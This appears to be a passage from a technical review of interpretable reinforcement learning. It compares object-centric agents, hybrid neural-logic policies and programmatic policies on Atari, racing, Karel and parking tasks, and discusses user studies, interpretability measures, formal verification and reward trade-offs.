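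This worked because the game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball with a small delay. In 100,000 frames of random play, the correlation between the paddle's height and the ball's was 0.996. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may have made the paddle the more reliable guide.

Delfosse and colleagues then tested the agents with the opponent invisible but still playing. Both the SCoBots and the pixel networks did no better than random play. Heat maps for the pixel networks had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked like evidence of sensible play.

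An invisible opponent also makes the picture unfamiliar, which could account for some of the networks' drop in performance. A second version, from the 2024 collection of altered Atari games *HackAtari*, avoids this problem by keeping the opponent visible. The opponent stops moving after it returns the ball, so its position is no longer a guide while the ball approaches the agent. Delfosse and colleagues cite results from both versions as reasons to distrust the heat maps.

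To correct the SCoBots, they removed the opponent from the list of objects, so the policy had to use something else.

| Agent | Ordinary Pong | Opponent invisible |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on pixels | 16.4 | Random level |
| SCoBot with all objects | 17.2 | Random level |
| SCoBot without the opponent | 17.5 | Can play |
| Random player | −20.7 | |

The correction did not reduce performance in the ordinary game. As with SYMPOL's tree in DistShift, the tree provided the hypothesis and a test in an altered game confirmed it.

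This kind of correction depends on a person knowing which concepts are unnecessary. In Boxing, SCoBots scored 69.0 with a pruned list of concepts and 97.1 with the full list, so the pruning may have removed something useful.

People can also use named concepts to write extra rewards, but these can lead to unintended behavior too. In a skiing game, Delfosse and colleagues first rewarded the agent based on its distance from the next two flags, and it learned to stop between them. After they added a reward for speed, the agents' average score was −6,530, versus −23,004 without guidance and −4,336 for people.

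### How a wrong position changes the action

One of the skiing trees turns right if the player's signed distance from the left flag is more than 15 pixels. If the true distance is 14 pixels but a detector overestimates it by 3, the tree receives 17 and turns right. Someone who reads the decision will see a sensible rule applied correctly to a wrong number. At a true distance of 40 pixels, the same error would not change the decision.

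Calculating relations between objects from their estimated positions can make errors larger. If the error in each position has a standard deviation of 3 pixels and the errors are independent, the error in the distance between two objects has a standard deviation of √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 pixels. A speed calculated from two successive positions has the same error per step. If a ball moves 2 pixels to the right per step and the errors follow a bell curve, it will seem to move left about 32% of the time.

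Delfosse and colleagues trained agents with errors of this size and also hid each object 5% of the time. The agents learned comparable policies in every game except Kangaroo. However, these were neural SCoBots, and a distilled tree could be more sensitive near its thresholds.

### Training the detector and the policy together

A detector trained separately isn't tuned to the objects that matter for the task. *End-to-End Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Textual Explanations* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced INSIGHT, which uses the reward to improve the detector. Large vision models first find and track the objects in about 10,000 frames of play, and a small network, the detector, learns from these examples to predict the objects' positions. A neural policy then plays the game using the detector's internal features, while a set of equations is trained to imitate that policy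 using only the predicted positions. Training adjusts the detector, the neural policy and the equations together, and the finished agent acts from the equations.

The table gives average scores over three runs. The last column is for a neural policy that received only the predicted positions.

| Game | INSIGHT | Network on pixels | Network on positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.9 | 20.4 | 19.8 |
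| Breakout | 410 | 260 | 357 |
| Seaquest | 2,666 | 1,805 | 1,411 |
| Beam Rider | 3,828 | 3,868 | 1,614 |
| Q*bert | 16,979 | 17,879 | 13,269 |

INSIGHT roughly matched or beat the pixel network in all nine games tested, while the network that took positions as input did worse than the pixel network in six. Positions therefore seem to be enough to express a good policy, but learning one from them seems harder without a better-informed policy to imitate.

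When Luo and colleagues kept the detector fixed during policy learning, performance fell in all five games for which they show this comparison in detail. Training the detector and policy together also made the positions used by the equations more accurate. In Pong, the average error fell from 3.1% of the screen to 1.3%, or about two to three pixels. In Freeway, it fell from 18.7% to 14.8%, which is still more than 20 pixels, yet INSIGHT scored 32.7, above the human score of 29.6. Either the policy needs only a rough idea of where things are, or the numbers labelled as positions contain other information that helps it.

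The second possibility is concept leakage, where a concept's value carries information its name doesn't mention. Luo and colleagues guard against one form of it. The detector produces coordinates even for an object that isn't on the screen, and no correct answer constrains them. Training could make these coordinates carry other information to the policy, so INSIGHT hides them from the equations. For visible objects, a penalty on position errors discourages leakage but doesn't rule it out. One could test for leakage by giving the equations true positions from OCAtari. If the score fell, the policy had probably adapted to something in the detector's numbers besides the true positions.

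INSIGHT also uses GPT-4 to explain the equations in words. In Pong, GPT-4's explanation showed that the decision was more sensitive to the opponent's paddle than to the ball, much as Delfosse and colleagues found. But it got the movement of the agent's own paddle wrong, possibly because the predicted positions fluctuated. A detection error can therefore affect the explanation as well as the action.

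### Which part of a hybrid is acting?

Some skills are hard to write as rules, such as dodging a coconut at the right moment. BlendRL therefore runs a neural policy on the pixels alongside a logic policy on the objects, and mixes their action probabilities:

probability = β × neural + (1 − β) × logic

The weight β lies between 0 and 1 and changes with the situation. In Kangaroo, where the player climbs ladders to rescue a young kangaroo, weighted rules favour the neural policy when a monkey or coconut is close and the logic policy when nothing is nearby.

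Shindo and colleagues left some skills out of GPT-4o's instructions, such as the kangaroo's ability to punch, so the neural policy had to learn these skills. The scores below are percentages of the gap between random and human play.

| Game | Neural (PPO) | NUDGE | SCoBots | BlendRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo | 26.1 | 112.1 | 149.7 | 474.4 |
| Seaquest | 14.8 | −3.6 | 52.2 | 94.7 |
| Donkey Kong | 28.4 | 1.7 | 5.8 | 48.4 |

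BlendRL had the best score in all three games, but its 94.7 for Seaquest probably doesn't mean near-human play by other standards. INSIGHT gets 58.2 in the same comparison, yet its 2,666 points are only about an eighth of the human score that Luo and colleagues list.

A reader can see β at every step, but this doesn't always settle which part is responsible for an action. Here is an invented case with β = 0.5:

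| Action | Neural | Logic | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punch | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Up | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Right | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Left | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The most likely action is "right", although the neural policy gives the highest probability to "punch" and the logic policy to "up", so neither policy alone explains the choice. Shindo and colleagues note that the mixture can become a strict switch, with the neural policy acting alone whenever β is above 0.5. That would remove the ambiguity, but their training discourages values of β close to 0 or 1 to keep both policies active. DiPRL did the opposite, penalising mixtures of programs so that one program could take over.

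Even with a strict switch, the readable part might cover the less critical decisions. In Seaquest, BlendRL relied mainly on logic early in training, then shifted towards the neural policy as it reached stages with more enemies. The rules explain how it collects divers and surfaces for air. When an enemy is close, a reader often has only a heat map of the neural policy's input.

### Testing the opaque part separately

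ReShap's trees are clearly only partly interpretable, because their readable rules test unreadable features, as in "feature 7 ≤ 0.3". This is less of a problem when the feature is the height of the ball. The detector is still opaque, but its output has a correct value, so a person can measure how often it is right without running the policy. An ordinary network that turns pixels into actions has no intermediate output that can be checked this way.

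However, the detector has to be tested on the kinds of images the agent will encounter. A policy may lead the agent into situations that are rare in the test set, which is the problem DAGGER addresses for imitation. Average accuracy can also hide the errors that matter most, such as those close to a threshold or those that occur whenever two objects overlap. Delfosse and colleagues suggest making the agents more robust with Kalman filters, which combine successive noisy measurements. They also report that detectors trained without labels can replace OCAtari once the agent is trained, but that performance drops.

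Joint training complicates the separate test, because changing the detector can change what the policy needs from it. INSIGHT's results suggest that the gain in performance can be worth this complication if someone checks the positions again after training. That check covers only the objects on the list, so a detector could score perfectly on locating the ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man even if the policy had no information about the walls.

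## Do programs generalise better than neural networks?

A policy that works in training may fail on a new race track or a larger grid, even if every measurement it receives is correct. Researchers call these situations out-of-distribution (OOD) because they don't come from the distribution the agent trained on. Several influential papers reported that programs handle them much better than neural networks do. If that holds, it would be a strong argument for readable policies and could make up for a lower score in training.

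### The case for programs

Verma and colleagues found in 2018 that a program for driving a racing car was slower than the neural network it imitated but transferred better to new tracks. They trained both on one track and ran them on two others of comparable difficulty, with no further training.

| Training track | New track | Network | Program, time per lap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG-Speedway-1 | CG track 2 | Crashed after 1,608 m | 101 s |
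| CG-Speedway-1 | E-Road | Crashed after 1,902 m | 112 s |
| Aalborg | Alpine 2 | Crashed after 1,688 m | 197 s |
| Aalborg | Ruudskogen | Crashed after 3,232 m | 200 s |

The program also coped better with faulty sensors. When the researchers blocked the readings for engine speed and track position with a probability of 50%, the network crashed after 21 metres on CG-Speedway-1, while the program lasted 1,976 metres. The program depends heavily on those two sensors, so the test didn't favour it.

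In Karel, a robot grid world, Trivedi and colleagues took programs that LEAPS had found on small grids and ran them on 100 × 100 grids. The programs for climbing stairs and solving a maze kept their perfect scores of 1.00, while the neural networks scored between 0 and 0.04.

The network scores are weaker evidence of poor generalisation than they look. One network took the whole grid as its input and couldn't accept a larger one, so the researchers had to retrain it from scratch. Its score of 0 on the large grid therefore shows a failure to learn rather than a failure to generalise. A second network had a memory and received the same perceptions as the program, but it had scored only 0.13 on the small staircase, so it had learned little that could transfer. A network learned the small task and then failed the large one only in the maze, where its score fell from 1.00 to 0.04.

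The third claim concerns the car in a tight parking space. In *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies that Inductively Generalize*, Inala, Bastani and colleagues (2020) trained a state machine that alternates between driving forward and backward until the car can get out, then switches to a third mode that straightens it. A narrower space only requires more repetitions, so the same machine should still work. They reported that it did, whereas neural networks that did well in the training spaces failed in narrower ones.

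### A network with less reason to speed

Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues repeated all three comparisons in *Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL*, first presented at a workshop in 2025 and revised in 2026. They suspected that the racing network crashed on new tracks because it had learned to drive too fast. If the training track never requires the car to slow down, nothing in training teaches the agent to do so, and it will crash at the first sharp turn on another track.

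The reward in this task favours speed and penalises drifting away from the middle of the track. Rajabpour and colleagues cut the weight on speed from 1 to 0.5 and trained 30 networks on the easier track. Only 13 learned to complete laps there. Of those, ten finished one of the new tracks (the paper gives this as 76%) and nine finished the other. Of 15 networks trained on Aalborg, four learned to complete laps there, and all four finished both new tracks.

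So a neural network can generalise in this task, but the cautious network that did so drove more slowly. It lapped the easier training track in 77 seconds, compared with 62 for the program and 54 for the original network.

The neural network was also unreliable to train. In 17 of the 30 training runs, it never learned to complete the training track. A developer could discard those networks, so ten out of 13 is a fair measure of how well the others generalise, but only ten of the 30 runs produced a network that could drive on the new track. The search for programs succeeded in all three of its runs, which is too few to show that it is reliable. In the larger tests that Verma and colleagues ran in 2019, the same search often produced programs that crashed the car. Nearly all the networks trained directly on Alpine 2 crashed too, so that track may have been hard for them.

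Rajabpour and colleagues conjecture that the programs would generalise less well if the search could find ones that drove faster. PROPEL's results give this some support. Its decision trees drove about as fast as the networks on G-Track and generalised better than the networks but less well than PROPEL's slower programs. Trees and programs also differ in other ways, so speed may not fully explain the result.

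The 2018 study had already suggested that a well-designed sketch acts as a regulariser, a restriction that keeps a policy from fitting its training data too closely. On this view, the restrictions of the language led the program to drive more slowly, without a developer having to reward caution. For the network, a developer had to foresee that new tracks would require slower driving and change the reward. The re-examination shows that the network's form didn't prevent it from generalising, but a developer who can't foresee what new tracks will require might still be better off with the program.

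Networks have also generalised in a more realistic simulator. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC* (Grooten, 2026) reports that a single neural policy can race 100 unseen vehicles in *Gran Turismo 7*. The agent receives no information about which conditions it faces and has to adapt from its recent experience. The study doesn't test whether a program could do the same.

### A Karel network that sees less

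In Karel, Rajabpour and colleagues changed what the network observes. A LEAPS program receives only the robot's four yes-or-no perceptions of its immediate surroundings, not the grid, and they gave a small network the same four inputs.

The four facts alone aren't enough, because the robot may perceive the same thing going up the stairs as going down. A network without memory would have to choose the same action in both cases. A program can choose different actions depending on the point it has reached in its code. Trivedi and colleagues had used an LSTM, a recurrent network that has to learn what to remember. Rajabpour and colleagues instead added the robot's last action to the input of an ordinary network.

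They trained this network on grids of 8 × 8 or 12 × 12 cells and tested it on 100 × 100 grids. Over 30 training runs, it kept a perfect score in four of five tasks: climbing stairs, solving a maze, adding to existing markers and visiting four corners. LEAPS had not achieved a perfect score on the last two, even on small grids.

This works because the network can receive only 80 different inputs, apart from the first step: 16 combinations of four yes-or-no facts, multiplied by five possible last actions. A larger grid adds no new inputs, so a large maze is a longer series of situations the network has already seen, and a rule such as "follow the right-hand wall" works at any size. In a larger maze, a network that sees the whole grid receives an input unlike anything in its training.

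The same change makes the network much easier to inspect. A person could make a table of its preferred action for each of the 80 inputs without studying its weights. The table would be a complete list of these actions, though it wouldn't explain the purpose of each one.

*Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues more generally for reducing an agent's situation to a small set of abstract states. It also points out that no learning algorithm can overcome training that is irrelevant to the new task. For example, an agent that has learned long division may know nothing useful about navigation.

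The network failed in the fifth task, Harvester, where the robot has to collect a marker from every cell. This is probably a memory problem. A robot that sweeps the grid row by row has to turn left at the end of one row and right at the end of the next, but its last action is a step forward both times, so it can't choose the direction from that action alone. The programs LEAPS produced also did poorly at Harvester, even on the small grid.

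To train their network, Rajabpour and colleagues listed values for five settings, giving 216 possible combinations, and chose the one with the best training score. At least four other combinations also generalised well, so the result doesn't depend on that one choice.

### Parking stayed difficult

For the parking task, Rajabpour and colleagues trained state machines with Inala and colleagues' method and compared them with deep Q-networks. The distance between the two parked cars was 12 to 13.5 units in training and 11 to 12 in the test. They ran each trained policy from 100 starting positions in both settings.

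| | State machines (30 runs) | Deep Q-networks (15 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting positions solved, training spaces | 26% | 86% |
| Starting positions solved, narrower spaces | 16% | 18% |
| Runs that solved all 100, training spaces | 2 | 6 |
| Runs that solved all 100, narrower spaces | 2 | 0 |

Whether the state machines or the networks generalise better depends on the measure. The state machines' success rate fell by only 10 percentage points in the narrower spaces, while the networks' fell by 68, but the state machines started from a much lower rate. On average, the two solved about the same share of the narrower spaces.

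The two state machines that solved everything are the best evidence for programs here. They show that a short routine can generalise completely once the search finds it, whereas none of the six networks that mastered the training spaces mastered the narrower ones. But there were few runs, so the difference could be due to chance. If each network had the same 2-in-30 chance of complete success, 15 runs would produce no successes more than a third of the time.

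The two methods also learned from different information. Inala and colleagues' teacher plans manoeuvres using the equations of the car's motion, while a deep Q-network has to learn by trial and error. Rajabpour and colleagues had to add a reward for the network to learn from, since the original task only checked whether the car was safe and had reached its goal.

The 2026 abstract of *Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL* states that networks "can match or exceed" programs at generalisation on the three benchmarks. The racing and Karel results support this, subject to the reservations about speed and reliability. The 2025 parking results are too mixed to support it on their own.

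### The policy, its inputs and its reward

In the original papers, the programs and networks being compared often differed in more than their form. In Karel, the program received four facts as input, while one of the networks received the whole grid. In racing, both policies could use 29 sensors, but the program for acceleration used only two. The programming language also limited how well the program could exploit a reward that favoured speed.

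Rajabpour and colleagues still used neural policies, but changed the inputs in one case and the reward in the other. Each change was enough to produce networks that generalised, so the earlier failures can't be due solely to the policies being networks rather than programs. That difference may still matter, but isolating its effect in racing would also require training programs with the cautious reward, and comparing programs and networks that lap the training track equally fast.

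The revised study proposes two conditions for generalisation. The first, expressivity, is that at least one policy of the chosen form works in the new setting. The second, discoverability, is that the training method can find such a policy. Inala and colleagues made much the same distinction in 2020, when they called their state machines "realizable" and "identifiable".

The parking and Karel tasks illustrate the difference. A decision tree can't express the parking routine from the current distances alone, but adding the last action to its inputs removes this obstacle without a loop or modes. The LSTM in Karel could in principle have remembered its last action, but training found a policy that used this information well only after the researchers supplied it directly.

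A policy that generalises may still be easier to find as a program, because programs tend to use few inputs. A condition such as "the car in front is closer than 0.31" depends on one measurement. A network usually combines all its inputs, so it can pick up a coincidence in the training data that doesn't hold elsewhere. The Pong agents that followed the opponent's paddle made this kind of mistake, but so did the readable tree, which suggests that choosing the right inputs matters for programs as well as networks.

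### A maze that needs a queue

If a table of 80 entries can solve a benchmark, the benchmark doesn't test what programs can do that networks can't. Rajabpour and colleagues therefore propose tasks that require data structures such as stacks and queues, which are hard for networks to learn. Both store a list of any length, but a stack returns the newest item first and a queue returns the oldest.

Their example is SparseMaze. In the ordinary Karel maze, the robot always has a wall beside it to follow. SparseMaze has corridors two cells wide, so a robot that follows one wall can walk past a goal on the other side. To search such a maze efficiently, the robot has to remember where it has been.

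The researchers used FunSearch, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and an automatic test scores each version. After 21 rounds, it produced breadth-first search, a standard algorithm that works as follows:

1. Put the starting cell in a queue.
2. Take the oldest cell out of the queue. If it contains the goal, return the path that led there.
3. Otherwise, add each open neighbouring cell that the search hasn't visited, along with the path to it, and go back to step 2.

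The search examines every cell one step away before any cell two steps away, so the first path it finds is one of the shortest. In a larger maze the queue gets longer, but the code stays the same. The program scored 1.00 on both 20 × 20 and 100 × 100 mazes, while a recurrent network averaged 0.09 and 0.11, respectively, over 30 runs.

Rajabpour and colleagues present this as a proof of concept, and the comparison has some of the same faults that they found in earlier work. The network hardly learned the small maze, so its low score on the large one is weak evidence about generalisation. The program reads the positions of the goal and every wall from the simulator, although the researchers describe the task as one for a robot that senses only the cells around it. It also plans its whole route before moving, using breadth-first search, which jumps between distant cells in a way that a real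 robot can't. The language model had very probably seen this textbook algorithm in training. The result also comes from a single run.

A fairer test would give both policies the same information. If the program had only local perceptions, it would have to map the maze as it moved and walk back from dead ends, and a stack is well suited to tracking the way back. Alternatively, the network could receive the full map, and the researchers could first check that it learns to solve the 20 × 20 mazes before testing it on larger ones.

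## How is interpretability measured, and what does it cost in reward?

Researchers seldom test whether people can read a policy that is meant to be readable. Saulières surveyed 238 papers on explainable reinforcement learning and found that only 55 included a user study and only 55 compared their explanations with those from another method. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) found user studies in 12 of 49 papers in an earlier survey, also called *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. They warn that it isn't enough to ask people whether they believe an explanation is useful, because people may be wrong.

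### Asking people what the agent will do next

A more direct test is whether an explanation helps people predict what the agent will do. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) ran this test in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, using a model-free agent that played a simplified version of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build bases and armies. The agent had four actions and nine state variables.

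The explanations came from a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. For example, building a supply depot increases the number of depots, which affects the size of the army, which affects how many enemy units and buildings the agent destroys. A person drew the arrows in advance, and equations fitted during the agent's training estimated the size of each effect. To explain an action, a program followed the arrows from the action to the reward and reported the first and last links.

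People could also ask why the agent didn't do something else. In one example, they asked why it built a supply depot instead of barracks. The agent had one depot and the equations gave three as the best number, so the answer was that more depots would do more towards the goal of destroying enemy units and buildings.

Madumal and colleagues recruited 120 people online and divided them into four equal groups. One group only watched the agent play. Another also read which variable each action was likely to increase. The other two received causal explanations, one with a simple graph and the other with a more detailed one. Everyone then watched eight new ten-second clips and chose what the agent would do next. A correct answer earned two points and "I don't know" earned one.

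| Explanation | Average score (out of 16) | Average correct predictions (out of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.53 | 4.2 |
| Relevant variable | 8.97 | 4.5 |
| Causal, detailed graph | 10.20 | 5.1 |
| Causal, simple graph | 10.90 | 5.5 |

Someone who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, and people who only watched the agent scored barely above that. The simple causal explanations added about 1.2 correct predictions out of eight. The group that received them did significantly better than the group without explanations (p = 0.006) and the group that read about relevant variables (p = 0.034). The detailed graph didn't significantly improve results over either of those two groups.

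The simple causal explanations did not significantly affect how much people trusted the agent. Madumal and colleagues suggest the agent may not have been a trustworthy player. If so, this is a good result, because an explanation that increased trust in a poor player would be misleading.

The study may also have used an unusually favourable task. When Madumal and colleagues used the causal equations to predict the agent's actions automatically, the predictions were right up to 95% of the time in StarCraft II. Accuracy was 64% to 72% in a lunar landing task, depending on the type of equation, and about 57% for a walking robot. People would probably learn less from explanations based on these less accurate equations.

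In *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the same group asked another 30 people to predict an agent's actions. This time the predictions were only meant to get people thinking before they wrote their own explanations, so the study isn't a second test of prediction.

### A small study with expert players

*CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) uses a statistical model to draw the arrows in a causal graph, so a person doesn't have to. Experts still choose the variables, such as the number of units of each type, and the model estimates from recorded games how a change in one affects the others. The resulting graph describes how the game develops when the agent plays. Zhang and colleagues say explicitly that it doesn't recover the network's internal reasoning.

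In a test of the graphs, eight experienced strategy-game players each saw a state of MicroRTS, a small research game, and predicted what would happen a few steps later, once with the causal graph for that state and once without it. All eight answered correctly with the graph, compared with four without it.

The difference is large, but the study is tiny. The totals suggest that each player gave one scored answer per condition, in which case four players were right both times and four were right only with the graph. If the graph made no difference, there would be a one in sixteen chance that all four players whose results differed did better with it. Players without the graph could also look back at earlier states, which players with it couldn't, and they saw SHAP values, which estimate how much each feature contributed to a decision. Zhang and colleagues describe the results as exploratory.

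The graphs weren't always easy to read. One showed that having more of one type of unit reduced the number of another type, and vice versa. This confused one expert until the experimenter explained that the arrows meant the agent had to choose which type to produce.

In separate automatic tests, Zhang and colleagues compared their causal graphs with ordinary decision trees trained to predict the same agents' actions. The graphs predicted 86% of actions correctly in a simplified MicroRTS, compared with 80% for the trees, but the trees did better in Cart Pole, with 94% against 91%. The experts weren't given a tree, so the study doesn't show whether a causal graph helps people more than a tree does.

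### Readable policies that few people have read

Both prediction studies tested post hoc explanations of neural networks. There is less evidence about policies that are interpretable by design, although a few people improved LEAPS programs by hand. Several user studies cited in Kohler and colleagues' 2025 paper on distillation found decision trees easier to understand than equations, but these studies tested classifiers rather than agents.

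The papers that introduced several of these approaches report no tests with people. The approaches include Xu and Fekri's logical rules for subtasks, DiPRL's programs, Ringer and Tokic's pruned trees, and Lehrach and colleagues' code world models. Other researchers may have tested similar agents with people. Saulières's count of user studies can't rule this out because he doesn't break it down by approach.

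Neither Madumal and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues asked participants to find a fault in an agent, although finding faults is one of the main reasons for wanting a readable policy. Researchers could plant a fault in a tree policy, give some people the tree and others only recordings of the agent, and compare how many in each group find the fault.

### Measuring the policy instead of the reader

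User studies are slow and expensive, so Kohler and colleagues looked for measurements that could replace them. They distilled expert networks for 16 tasks into 15 kinds of small policy:

- linear policies, which calculate weighted sums of the state's features
- decision trees of five sizes
- oblique decision trees of five sizes, in which each test uses a weighted sum instead of a single feature
- small neural networks of four sizes

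This produced about 40,000 policies. Around 35,000 were for simple control tasks, 5,000 were for simulated robots, and only 400 were for Atari games.

For each policy, they measured how long a computer takes to choose an action and the policy's size in bytes. The first is a proxy for the work of following a single decision, and the second for the work of reading the whole policy. These are the two versions of simulatability that Lipton distinguished.

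The measurements are meaningless if each policy is left in its original software. The code that runs a policy may be only `policy.predict(state)`, whether the policy is a tree with four nodes or one with 128. Software libraries also do many calculations at once, which a person can't do. When Kohler and colleagues measured the policies in their original software, those of the same kind scored almost the same whatever their size.

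They therefore "unfolded" every policy, rewriting it as plain Python that carries out one operation after another. The MountainCar program with three weighted sums is an example. After unfolding, larger policies of the same kind took longer to run and took up more space, as expected if the measures reflect a reader's effort. Unfolding also made different kinds of policy comparable, because they all used the same language and ran on the same processors.

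The two measures can still rank a tree and a small network in opposite orders. LunarLander, a simulated landing task, has eight inputs and four actions. Suppose one policy for it is a network with two hidden layers of four units each, and another is a full decision tree seven tests deep.

| | Small network | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| To read the whole policy | 76 numbers | 127 tests and 128 actions |
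| To choose one action | 64 multiplications, plus additions | 7 comparisons |

The tree is longer than the network, but each decision uses only a small part of the tree, whereas the network uses all of its parts every time. Kohler and colleagues found the same pattern. Trees were more interpretable than networks when measured by running time, but when measured by size, a network could be more interpretable than a tree with a similar number of parameters.

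### What time and size leave out

Kohler and colleagues argue that their measures lead to conclusions similar to those of user studies. The two do agree in broadly ranking trees above networks for how easy a decision is to follow. That agreement doesn't show that the measures can predict which of two trees a person would understand better.

The measures don't account for what variables mean. The MountainCar program refers to the car's velocity as `s[1]`. Renaming it `velocity` would help a reader, but it would also lengthen the program, making it less interpretable when measured by size. A test on "feature 7" scores about the same as a test on the height of the ball.

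Running time probably also understates the advantage of trees. A computer takes little longer to multiply a velocity by 30.830 than to check whether it is above zero, but a person finds the multiplication far harder.

Loops also complicate the measurement. A Karel program can be short because it repeats a few instructions, but writing out each repetition makes it long, and its length then depends on the state. Kohler and colleagues acknowledge that their method would need more work to handle loops. None of their 40,000 policies is a program with loops, so the study can't show whether such programs are easier to read than trees.

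Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2024) used a language model as the reader instead. The model explained policies written as programs, and each policy's interpretability score was based on how well it did so. In principle, such a score can reflect clear names and structure, which a byte count can't. Kohler and colleagues object that querying a language model is too inefficient for large experiments like theirs.

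A more basic weakness is that a language model has seen far more code than most people, so it may easily recognise a PID controller that would baffle them. Its explanation may also sound convincing but be wrong, as GPT-4's was about the paddle in INSIGHT's Pong agent. Before such scores can replace user studies, someone has to show that the scores predict which programs people find easy to understand.

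### Proving things about a policy

Formal verification, by contrast, can establish a fact about a policy that nobody has read. In an example from Kohler and colleagues, a program called a solver searches for any state in LunarLander where the lander is close to the ground and the policy would push it downwards. If the solver finds one, there is a risk of a crash. If it proves that none exists, the policy can't make this particular mistake.

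This question is easy to answer for a decision tree because each leaf has one action and covers a range of values for each feature. The solver only has to look for a leaf whose action pushes downwards and whose ranges include states near the ground. A tree with 128 leaves needs at most 128 checks.

A neural network is harder to check. In a common type of network, each hidden unit outputs zero if its input is negative and otherwise passes the input on unchanged, so the network applies a different formula for each combination of units that are on and off. Eight hidden units have 256 combinations, and 32 have about 4.3 billion. Solvers can often rule out many combinations at once, but in the worst case the number they must check grows exponentially with the number of units.

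Kohler and colleagues timed verification on their small networks, using 500 random questions per task. They counted only the questions for which the solver proved that no such state existed, since that is the desired answer for a safety property. Verification took longer for networks that were larger or slower to run, consistent with the exponential growth that earlier theoretical work predicted. However, random questions rarely correspond to real dangers, and how to choose questions that cover all the risks is still an open problem.

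They left trees out of this experiment because verifying them requires a different solver, so a difference in verification time could be due to the software. They make the same objection to Bastani and colleagues, who compared verification times for VIPER's trees and for networks and concluded that trees are more interpretable.

Programs can also be quick to verify. Verma and colleagues proved a smoothness property of one of PROPEL's racing programs in 0.49 seconds. They proved only one property of a very short program, so the result doesn't show how long harder proofs would take.

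Fast verification isn't evidence that a person can read the policy, as VIPER's half-cheetah tree with its thousands of nodes illustrates.

### Does a readable policy earn less?

Many people assume that interpretability must reduce reward. A simple argument for this is that restricting a policy's form can remove good options but can't add any. If a network can imitate every readable policy almost perfectly, the best network must be at least about as good as the best readable policy.

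The argument compares the best possible policies, but training rarely finds them. A readable policy can earn more reward in practice because it was easier to find, or because its restrictions kept it from learning behavior that failed in testing. Any measured difference in reward therefore depends on both what the readable form can express and how close training came to the best policies.

Interpretable agents clearly perform worse in some tasks. Ringer and Tokic's half-cheetah tree earned little more than half of its network's reward, and PROPEL's racing programs were slower than the neural network on the three tracks where the network usually finished.

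But most of those programs also finished the two tracks where the network usually crashed, partly because PROPEL started from a handwritten controller. PROPEL's trees matched or beat the network's lap time on two of the first three tracks, so the loss in performance depended on the type of readable policy as well as the task.

Kohler and colleagues also found no single pattern relating reward to interpretability in their distilled policies. They took the best policy of each kind, reran it for 100 new episodes so that a lucky score wouldn't count, and compared its reward with the two measures of interpretability.

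In LunarLander, policies could be simplified up to a point without losing reward, and a small network was the best compromise between interpretability and reward. In Pong, where 20 numbers describe the objects, the best compromise was a tree. Both measures of interpretability gave these results. In Seaquest, where the state has 180 numbers, none of the distilled policies solved the task.

Kohler and colleagues conclude that solving Pong requires a minimum level of interpretability, but this holds only among the small policies they compared. They counted Pong as solved when a policy reached the lower of the expert network's score and a human score, so the expert had solved it by definition. The result shows that a small tree can imitate this expert better than a small network can, but it doesn't show that opaque networks are worse at Pong.

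The failure in Seaquest isn't conclusive either. Kohler and colleagues trained relatively few policies for Atari games, and their largest trees were small for a state with 180 values. INSIGHT's equations scored 2,666, above Kohler and colleagues' threshold of 2,000, although with different inputs and a different training method. Still, the number of values in the state was the best predictor of how simple a good policy could be. This estimate comes from only 16 tasks, but it makes sense because a policy that depends on many values has to include them all.

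Kohler and colleagues also cite two earlier results as evidence that interpretability need not reduce reward. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) showed that linear policies can solve simulated robot tasks for which people usually use deep networks. Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022) proved that a small oblique decision tree can always solve a certain kind of maze optimally.

Kohler and colleagues question whether the second result concerns interpretability, since nobody checked whether people can read such trees. The same question applies to the linear policies. Half-cheetah has 17 inputs and six outputs, so a linear policy for it contains 102 weights.
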